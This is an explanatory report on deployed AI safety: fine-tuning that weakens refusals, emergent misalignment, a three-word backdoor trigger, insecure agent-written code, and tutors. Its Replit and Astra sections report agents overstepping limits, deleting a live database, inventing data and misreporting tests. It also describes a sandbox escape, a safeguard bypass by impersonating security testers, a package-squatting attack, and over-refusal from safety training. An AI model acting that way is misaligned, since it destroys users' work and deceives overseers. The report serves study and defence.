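All of these experiments used models far smaller than those in leading products. The largest models whose abilities researchers tried to limit, in *Deep Ignorance*, had 6.9 billion parameters and no training as chatbots. There is some reason to expect filtering to keep working as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents, and compared models across a hundredfold range of computing. Filtering worked better on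 larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much computing to do as well on the unwanted subject as an unfiltered one.

But 1.8 billion parameters is small, and the trend may not continue in larger models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as unknown whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more thorough filtering. A capable enough model might also work out dangerous facts from the harmless text that remains, just as a good chemist can work out a lot about weapons from a chemistry textbook that doesn't mention them.

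O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked. The studies of pruning, unlearning and rank limits tested research models, and none mentions a tutor or coding assistant on sale that uses its methods. A school that rents a closed model can't apply any of these methods itself, but it can ask the developer what material was left out of the model's training and whether anyone has since tried to train the model on it.

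## Does fine-tuning a model for one job weaken its safeguards?

A model uses the same weights to do its job and to refuse dangerous requests. If a school fine-tunes a general model on tutoring conversations, the training that improves its explanations of fractions can also change how it responds to a request for a phishing email.

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights only to reduce its loss on the new examples. If those examples are all lessons on fractions, training doesn't penalize a change that improves the lessons but stops the model from refusing harmful requests.

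Safeguards also seem fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply and that it depends on a small share of the weights. A model that starts with "I can't help with that" will normally go on to refuse, so fine-tuning that teaches it to answer immediately could undo much of the protection.

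### Harmless training data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on harmless public datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share of replies rated 5, before and after one pass through the data.

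| Model | Training data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

Deliberately harmful training did much more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers cost less than $0.20 and raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent.

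These models are now old, and the harmless datasets were general, so the table doesn't show what happens when a deployer trains a model on a single subject. Later studies tested this. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that Llama-2 and Mistral models became easier to attack after training on school mathematics problems, on judging the sentiment of film reviews, or on code. *SafeCOMM* (2025) found the same for three telecommunications datasets.

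Longer training may also weaken safeguards, but the evidence conflicts. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), safety fell steadily as training went on, though less with mathematics and code than with harmful data. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes through the Alpaca dataset didn't necessarily reduce safety further, but a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally did.

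### Medical models compared with their originals

Several 2026 studies compare models fine-tuned for medicine with the models they came from. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe responses rose by 59.6 percentage points in UltraMedical, a Llama model, and by 10.1 points in another, JSL-Med. In a third model, Aloe-Beta, the share fell from 59.7 to 23.9 per cent. Aloe-Beta's developers had included safety-focused medical examples in its training, which probably helped. But the comparison also makes Aloe-Beta look better than it should, because it started from a Llama model without the safety training that chat models get.

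*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found the opposite for two of these model families: UltraMedical was safer than its original model, and Aloe was less safe. These models were doing a different task, controlling a robot, and the studies may also have used different versions or starting points. A deployer can't assume that a safety result from one job holds for another.

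*JMedEthicBench* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using multi-turn conversations in Japanese. Medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50, and that of the larger Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), another medical version of Qwen3-8B gave biased judgements in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's demographic details, compared with 6 of 40 for the original. That difference is weak evidence, because two equally biased models would differ by at least this much about 11 per cent of the time.

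On balance, medical fine-tuning tends to weaken safeguards, though the size of the effect varies widely. None of these four studies tested a model fine-tuned for law or education, so a school would have to measure the effect on its own tutor.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow field can also make it give hostile or deceptive answers to innocent questions about other subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The best-known experiment is in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), which first appeared in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks.

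The fine-tuned GPT-4o also behaved differently outside programming. When a user complained about their husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a small set of selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent for fine-tuned versions of the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for those of weaker models.

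Two controls help explain the result. Models trained on secure code didn't develop the problem, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Since the flawed code was the same, it can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues think the apparent intent matters, because giving someone unsafe code without telling them looks malicious.

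Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, while other models trained to comply with such requests did so without becoming broadly hostile. A deployer who retests only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

Other teams have found the effect with different data. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sporting advice produced misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and education, with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers in any subject. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger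 effect than obvious ones.

### Does this apply to ordinary specialised models?

The correct answers in Wang and colleagues' experiment are much closer to what a real deployer would use, and training on them did not cause emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found the same across eight open-weight models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They used 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and, for 12 of them, a harmless version with the same questions but good answers. Training on the harmless versions had almost no effect.

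A school that trains its tutoring model on correct lessons can therefore expect the model to refuse harmful requests somewhat less often, but has little reason to expect hostile answers about unrelated subjects.

Mistakes in the training data could blur this distinction. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers and saw mild misalignment when 25 per cent of the health answers, or 75 per cent of the code, were bad. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave more dangerous answers when only 10 per cent of its training data was incorrect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), by contrast, half the training data was bad advice and half was ordinary chat, and only one of six models became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18 per cent. Deployers therefore cannot rely on any particular percentage of bad data being safe.

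Checking the text of fine-tuning examples may not be enough if another model wrote them. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a misaligned model that generated lists of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training a model on the remaining lists could still make it misaligned. Anyone who uses a model to generate tutoring examples should test that model as well as check the examples.

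The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on questions outside the training subject. Their score is the change in a behaviour's rate after fine-tuning divided by the largest possible increase, so a rise from 60 to 80 per cent scores 0.5. The average over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost general ability, which may account for part of its score. Qwen3.8's score may be low because the training method reached too little of its unusual architecture to change its behaviour.

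### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into patterns, or features, that people can try to interpret. They looked for features that had become more active after training on bad answers. They named one the "toxic persona" feature because it is normally active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less common.

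Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Making a malicious character more prominent is an easy way to get better at giving bad advice, but that character also behaves badly in other situations. The evidence for this is good in GPT-4o, because changing the feature could either increase or reduce the bad behaviour.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal states while processing a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that another proposed internal sign, a sudden turn in the direction in which the weights change, didn't consistently accompany the bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause of emergent misalignment as still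 contested.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to mix harmful requests, paired with proper refusals, into the training data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, its rate of harmful replies rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. With 500 refusal examples added to Alpaca, the rate was 19.7 per cent, so more than half of the increase remained. Adding 1,000 examples did no better.

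Too much safety training brings back over-refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training only on hostile prompts cut successful jailbreaks of an 8-billion-parameter model from 11.5 per cent to about 3 per cent or less, but raised refusals of plain, harmless requests from 4.5 per cent to between 32 and 36 per cent. Safety training can also make a model worse at its job. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning for medical safety reduced accuracy on medical exam questions from 58.9 to 46.0 per cent, while the paper's own method, which works from written safety policies, kept it at 57.3 per cent.

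LoRA, the standard method for training fewer parameters, can save deployers money, but they can't count on it to preserve a model's safeguards. It freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), models fine-tuned this way on a harmless dataset refused only 60.5 to 65.5 per cent of harmful requests. A modified method that protects the internal states involved in refusal kept the rate at about 95 per cent. Emergent misalignment also occurs with the smallest possible LoRA addition.

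A deployer can also repair a model after fine-tuning. *SafeCOMM* merged a model fine-tuned on telecommunications data with a safety-trained model, and the result responded to harmful requests nearly as safely as the safety-trained one. To reverse emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1 per cent. Correct health advice worked almost as well, although some other bad behaviours didn't fully return to their original levels.

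That quick repair may not be reliable. Rao and colleagues first found that a model trained on bad financial advice recovered after 40 good examples and then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

### Retesting after every fine-tune

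None of these remedies is dependable, so the deployer has to test the fine-tuned model and the original with the same questions, compare the results, and repeat the test after each new round of training. Downloaded models need the same test. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) notes that organisations often reuse other people's fine-tuned models without full details of how they were trained.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows mathematically that the average score can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the school tests its tutor on 500 harmful requests, and the new version answers ten that the old one refused. The refusal rate falls by only 2 percentage points, but all ten requests might be about self-harm. The school should check the refusal rate for each kind of harm separately.

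It should also include harmless questions, to detect both over-refusal and emergent misalignment. A few questions aren't enough. Domingues and colleagues trained models on insecure code that had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment work, even though their own larger test found more discrimination. Some questions should resemble the tutor's normal work, because Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when a question's format resembled the training data.

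Retesting a fine-tuned model is much better at finding accidental damage than sabotage. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave badly only when a request ended with three particular words. The model gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2 per cent of test requests without those words, close to the original model's 1.8 per cent, and to 63.3 per cent when the words were added.

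## How safe are coding assistants?

A coding assistant can refuse every harmful request in a test and still do damage while carrying out ordinary ones. It might write a login form that lets unauthorized users in, or delete the wrong data while tidying up a project. The severity of the damage depends on what the assistant can access, and coding assistants can now access much more than they could five years ago.

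### From completing lines to running projects

In June 2021 GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, released an early version of its assistant Copilot. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues explain in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) that Copilot read parts of a program while the user typed and suggested how to continue it. A suggestion had no effect until the user inserted it, which only added text to the editor.

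Agents have since taken over many of the user's steps. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents that could read a whole project, write the missing files, and build and run the program. They had up to 500 turns and worked with no person involved. Some agents also work on software that people are already using. Replit's agent, for example, builds an app on the company's platform and can change the app's database.

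A rule limiting Copilot to programming would suit a modern coding agent just as well. But an agent with the right password can run a command that erases a customer database, which Copilot could only have suggested in 2021.

### Flaws in generated code

Ordinary coding assistants write some insecure code, though Betley and colleagues had to fine-tune GPT-4o on insecure code to make it write such code most of the time. A model tends to produce the most likely continuation of a program, which isn't always the safest one, and the public code it was trained on contains many mistakes. In one of Pearce and colleagues' examples, the user types the number of items on a shopping list and a short program reserves memory for that many. The program works if the user types 12, but it treats −1 as a number in the billions.

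Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs, each with a place where a careless continuation would introduce a known type of weakness. Copilot suggested up to 25 continuations for each, which gave 1,689 complete programs. The team checked them with an automatic scanner where possible and by hand otherwise, and found about 40 per cent vulnerable. They had picked risky places on purpose, so the figure doesn't apply to everything Copilot wrote. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share was 27 per cent, down from about 37 per cent.

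A programmer might catch these mistakes. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, five small programming tasks that involved security. Everyone could search the web, and 33 people chosen at random could also ask an OpenAI model for help. The table shows how many solutions were secure.

| Task | With the assistant (%) | Without it (%) |
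|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21 | 43 |
| Sign a message | 3 | 21 |
| Open files from one folder only | 12 | 29 |
| Add an entry to a database | 36 | 50 |
| Turn a number into text, in the language C | 21 | 14 |

The study doesn't prove that assistants make code less secure, though it is often cited as proof. When the researchers combined all five tasks and allowed for experience, the difference had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. One of the individual results also looks doubtful. According to the text, 36 per cent of the database solutions written with the assistant were open to an attack like the one on the login form, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The paper's table gives 21 per cent for the others, a discrepancy of two people in a control group of 14. If the table is right, a difference as large as that between 36 and 21 per cent would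 arise by chance about three times in ten.

It may matter more that, on every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to give insecure answers, and 87 per cent of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had written.

### Do newer models write safer code?

*BaxBench* (2025) tested models on 392 tasks in which they wrote the server side of a web application. It checked whether each program worked and then attacked it. The best model produced a program that was both correct and secure in 35 per cent of tasks. Attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

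Coding agents have improved much more at writing programs that work than at writing secure ones. The security company Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* ranks combinations of a model and the agent software around it. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 62.6 per cent of the league's tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 84.9 per cent in Cursor, but the share of secure solutions was nearly the same, at 22.4 and 24.0 per cent. Endor Labs has since ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on both measures. The company sells security products, so it may benefit from low scores, but other researchers have found much the same.

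Wu and colleagues started from 150 real security weaknesses, most of them from public records and the rest from code at the companies where their security experts worked. They removed the code around each weakness and asked an agent to write it again from a description that explained what the code should do but never mentioned security. Each weakness became three tasks: filling in part of a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project (about 4,100 lines on average). Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether the original attack still succeeded.

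The six agents produced working programs in 74 to 91 per cent of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best at producing programs that were both working and secure, succeeding in 25.1 per cent of tasks. The others succeeded in 16.4 to 24.7 per cent. Security didn't get worse when the agents wrote more of the project, and it improved for GPT-5.6 Sol. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the flawed design around it.

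One agent, Kimi-K3, had to write a feature that imports settings from an archive. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed an error with damaged archives, and its program passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the program failed all four security tests. It read the files with a standard tool that lets a file specify software to start, so an attacker could upload an archive that starts software of their choice. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same tool.

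Every task contained a spot where programmers had already made a serious mistake, and for the public cases the researchers chose the ones hardest to repair, so these scores don't mean that three quarters of all the code agents write is insecure. The agents may also have seen the original projects in training. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reproduced the old code from memory, including the flaw. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, and a Qwen model helped write the tests, although that model ranked in the middle of the models tested.

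The experiment most useful to deployers added one sentence to each task, asking the agent to make the program secure as well as functional.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder (%) | With reminder (%) | Working, with reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7 | 46.2 | 87.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3 | 38.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0 | 37.6 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0 | 19.1 | 70.4 |

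With a one-sentence reminder about security, three of the four models improved a great deal and produced almost as many working programs as before. So these models could write more secure code than they did without the reminder. A deployer could put the reminder in the system prompt, where it would probably help too, though the study tested it only in the task. Even with the reminder, almost half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs had the flaw.

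The reminder did little to prevent weaknesses that depend on an unstated rule. Without the reminder, the six models made 144 attempts at tasks where a program could reveal private data, and only one both worked and kept the data private. It's a little unfair to blame the agent for this, because it has no information about who may see what unless someone provides it. For example, a school that asks for a page listing test marks should add that each pupil may see only their own.

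A second model could also review the first one's code. On 44 per cent of the tasks, at least one of the six agents produced a secure solution. That is well above the best single score, so the agents don't all make the same mistakes. But the figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that someone can tell which of the six programs is secure. The study didn't test whether a model can do this by reviewing code. Until someone shows that such reviews work, a person with security training should still read code that handles passwords, payments or private data, particularly as the company that ships the program may be held responsible for its defects.

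### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on *packages*, ready-made pieces of software that programmers download by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. The name usually sounds right, and an honest mistake of this kind would only produce an error message. The trouble is that almost anyone can add a package to a registry, so an attacker can turn the mistake into an attack:

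1. The attacker asks popular models large numbers of programming questions and notes which invented names keep coming up.
2. The attacker publishes a harmful package under one of those names.
3. The next time a model recommends the name, the download succeeds and the attacker's code gets onto the programmer's machine.

*PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers used to have to guess which names people would mistype, but can now collect likely names from the models. Collecting these names and registering packages under them takes little effort, and there is some evidence that developers will install the packages. The security researcher Lanyado, whose work *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites, found that developers did so once packages with invented names were on a registry.

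Estimates of how often models invent package names vary widely. The largest study that *PackMonitor* describes used about 40,000 programming questions to collect more than a million recommendations from 16 models. According to *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), early work by Spracklen and colleagues found that the rate depends on the model, its size and the programming language.

A more recent test, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), found that 24.7 per cent of the Python packages recommended by eight models didn't exist. The figure rises to 32.3 per cent if the count wrongly includes components that come with Python but aren't in the package registry. Some of the models were very small, and one with 1.5 billion parameters invented almost half of the names it gave, so the rate for leading products is probably lower.

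Retrieval cut the share to 11.5 per cent, the best result among the seven remedies in the study, while one of the others raised it to 32.3 per cent. An agent could also look up each name before installing it. That catches names that match no package, but it fails against the attack because by then the package exists. A company is better protected if its agent can install only packages that a person has approved. This access limit works even if the model keeps inventing names.

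### The Replit database deletion

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. In July 2025 he was trying out *vibe coding*, which means describing a program in ordinary language and having an agent write the code. He used Replit's agent and was blogging about it by 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). His app was a front end for a database of business contacts. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reports that the database listed 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, and that Lemkin spent more than $600 in a few days.

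By the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin was already complaining about unrequested changes, overwritten code and made-up data, though he still liked the agent's writing and its response to his ideas. He had told it to observe a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody changes anything. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database.

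When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a catastrophic failure of judgement. It's better to treat this reply as more generated text, since a model can produce a plausible account of its own behaviour without a record of the cause. Newspapers repeated it as if it were a confession. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry adds that the agent had reportedly produced false test results and invented data.

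The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the database back, and he believed it. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback that returns the whole app, including the database, to an earlier state. Replit recovered the data, according to the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive apologised, so the deletion itself isn't in dispute.

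### Which limits would have prevented it?

Lemkin had given the agent clear instructions, but it still had permission to delete everything. Several ordinary access limits would have stopped the deletion or reduced the damage, but a topic limit wouldn't have helped, because changing a database was part of the agent's job.

*Separate test data* would have helped most. With this safeguard, the agent works on a copy of the app that has its own database, and it has no password for the live database. The same command would then have erased the copy, which Lemkin could have replaced in minutes. The copy should contain invented contacts so that a leak harms nobody. Replit added this kind of separation after the incident.

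*Read-only credentials* help when the agent needs to look at live data, for instance to find out why a customer's record won't load. The agent logs in with an account that can read records but not change them, and the database software rejects any command to delete. An agent that builds apps can't always use such an account because it has to create and alter tables. It could have one account with read-only access to the live database and another with full access to a copy.

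*Human approval* means that software holds back certain commands until a person agrees. Lemkin had asked for this in the conversation, but a model can fail to follow such an instruction. If Replit had built the same rule into the software, the deletion would have waited for his approval. Approval works badly when the agent asks too often, because people stop reading the requests. Someone who vibe codes may also not recognise a dangerous command. It makes sense to ask only before deletions, payments and changes to the live app, and to describe the effect in plain language, such as "This will permanently erase 1,206 contacts".

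*Backups* don't prevent mistakes, but they can limit the damage to a few hours of lost work. The agent must not be able to delete them. The owner also has to know that they exist and how to restore them without asking the agent, a condition that was not met here. Restoring a backup also discards any good work done since it was made.

None of these limits would have stopped the agent from inventing data or falsely reporting that tests had passed. To guard against this, separate software should run the tests and show the results directly to the user.

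All four measures were standard practice long before language models. An experienced engineer would probably have set them up, but vibe coding is meant for people who aren't engineers, so the deployer has to provide them by default. The measures also help when the same damage has another cause, such as an agent acting on hostile instructions hidden in a file it reads. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) considers this impossible to prevent in general, although defences against specific attacks are improving.

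### When the user is the attacker

Access limits of this kind protect users from their own assistant, but they do much less to protect other people from a user who runs the assistant on a private machine. Restricting the assistant to coding still allows requests for attack programs, because those are code too.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is backed by the Chinese state. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had used Claude, the model that also runs Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

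The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company testing its clients' defences. Real security companies routinely look for open connections, try weak passwords and write programs that exploit a flaw, with the owner's permission. Without that permission the same commands are a crime, but the code doesn't show whether it was given. A filter that only checked whether each step was programming would have approved them all, and a much more sophisticated filter might have too if it checked each step in isolation.

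This account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing both how capable its model is and how well it catches abuse. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is its own estimate. Even so, Anthropic detected the group through its own monitoring, because it could see activity across many requests. A deployer that offers a coding assistant could similarly watch for accounts that probe many unrelated organisations. The problem has continued, and Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 is filed under 37 GTG-type labels in an index of threat reports.

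Some restrictions cover only part of programming. The public version of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, for example, refuses advanced cyber requests. In September 2026 OpenAI said the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this means that with suitable tools the model could find new weaknesses and work out how to attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

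A limit like this should stop some attackers, especially those who couldn't write the attack themselves. It will also get in the way of honest programmers who want to test their own login forms. There are already signs of this with another developer's model. In Wu and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5 failed some tasks because Anthropic's safety system rejected the request, although every task asked only for ordinary software. The limit also has to hold against people who lie about their purpose, as GTG-1002 did to get in.

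### Agents that exceed their permission

The Replit agent ignored a code freeze in 2025, and more capable models have also acted without authorisation. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises before its release, with OpenAI's usual safeguards off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an unauthorised *supply-chain attack*, which means planting harmful code in software that other people use. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which was tested fewer times.

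In some runs Astra went ahead even though its instructions prohibited anything not on a list. In its written reasoning, it sometimes identified an action as outside the limits and then justified it as harmless. The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. That could explain part of the result, but a company can't rely for safety on an agent always guessing correctly whether its actions are real.

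OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 for ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, and it gave inaccurate reports of what it had done, both faults that Lemkin had complained of.

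The new model was also better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to train an agent to get past obstacles but still stop at the ones people put there on purpose. The two can look alike to the agent. A missing password, for example, might be a programmer's oversight or a deliberate barrier, and an agent that has learned to work around oversights will sometimes work around deliberate barriers too.

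Deployers have good reason to rely on access limits instead of instructions, but those limits can fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent in training, which was supposed to be offline, found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes, according to Mint, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A coding agent with access to a live database could do a lot of damage in that time, so deployers should have the alarm cut off the agent's access automatically and let a person decide when to restore it.

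## How safe are AI tutors?

An AI tutor that can access only the day's exercises can't delete a database, as a coding assistant might. It can still do a pupil's thinking for them, so that they finish every exercise but learn very little.

A general chatbot normally gives the answer when asked, but a tutor should hold it back, give a hint and let the pupil try again. Restricting a tutor to its subject doesn't make it do this, because a request for the answer is still on topic. A tutor also has to follow a syllabus, and many of its users are children.

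Khanmigo, which the education charity Khan Academy built on GPT-4, is one of the best-known tutors of this kind. By September 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also had study modes, meant to guide students with questions and hints. Students can still use the ordinary chatbot, so a study mode protects only those who choose it. Hamsa Bastani, who researches AI tutors at the University of Pennsylvania, says in *AI at School* that earlier studies found gains among highly motivated students, usually only the top 5 per cent, and that typical students want to solve the problem and move on.

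### An open chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested an open chatbot and a restricted tutor on nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without help. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

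The groups differed only during practice. The first group had the textbook and course notes. The second also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that was instructed to help with the current problem. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with a longer prompt instructing it to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also supplied the correct solution to every problem, the usual mistakes and advice on how to respond to them.

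The table shows average marks as percentages. Each figure for an AI group is the average of the group without AI plus the effect estimated in the team's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Group | Practice, with help (%) | Exam, without help (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The GPT Base group scored 48 per cent higher in practice than pupils who had no AI, but 17 per cent lower in the exam. The GPT Tutor group scored 127 per cent higher in practice than pupils who had no AI, and about the same in the exam. The margin of error for GPT Tutor's exam result is about 2.5 marks either way, so it may have slightly lowered or raised exam scores.

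Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils using GPT Base were mostly copying. The pupils' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and they failed to catch slips in arithmetic that they should have noticed if they were following the working. GPT Base's wrong answers do not seem to explain the harm. When the researchers asked it for the answer ten times on each of 57 practice problems, it was right only 51 per cent of the time, but its mistakes in reasoning on a practice problem had no clear effect on how its users did on the matching exam problem.

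Copying from GPT Tutor was much harder. Its users sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help with a step or offered their own attempts. That probably explains why the restricted design avoided most of the harm.

The trial doesn't establish why this extra effort failed to raise exam scores. One possible reason is that the prompt let the model reveal the next step when a pupil was stuck, so a pupil who kept getting stuck could collect most of a solution one hint at a time. GPT Tutor's users got about twice as many marks with its help as without it, which means that much of their success in practice depended on that help. The pupils without AI were also studying during that time, with a textbook.

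The pupils were poor judges of how the tools had affected their learning. Those who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. If a school asks its pupils whether a tutor works, their answers will probably be too favourable.

A university course on mathematical proof showed the same gap between assisted and unassisted work. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) found that access to a tutor called GPTutor raised homework scores by 2.7 points but didn't raise exam scores.

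### When ordinary ChatGPT helped

An unrestricted chatbot doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. In half the sessions, students were allowed to use AI and were given an ordinary ChatGPT account. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead.

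Participants in both trials knew that a test was coming, so this can't explain the different results, but the difference in tasks may. Most people learn mathematics by working through exercises, and GPT Base let pupils skip that work. The undergraduates mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things, and they spent a little more of their time reading and a little less writing. They were also older and attended a selective college.

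How the students used ChatGPT also seemed to matter. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays, but a week later, without AI, they wrote no better than students who had never had access. This group was only 9 per cent of the AI users, or about seven people, and they had chosen to use it that way. The pattern fits the Turkish result, but it's weak evidence by itself.

### Tutors with more support behind them

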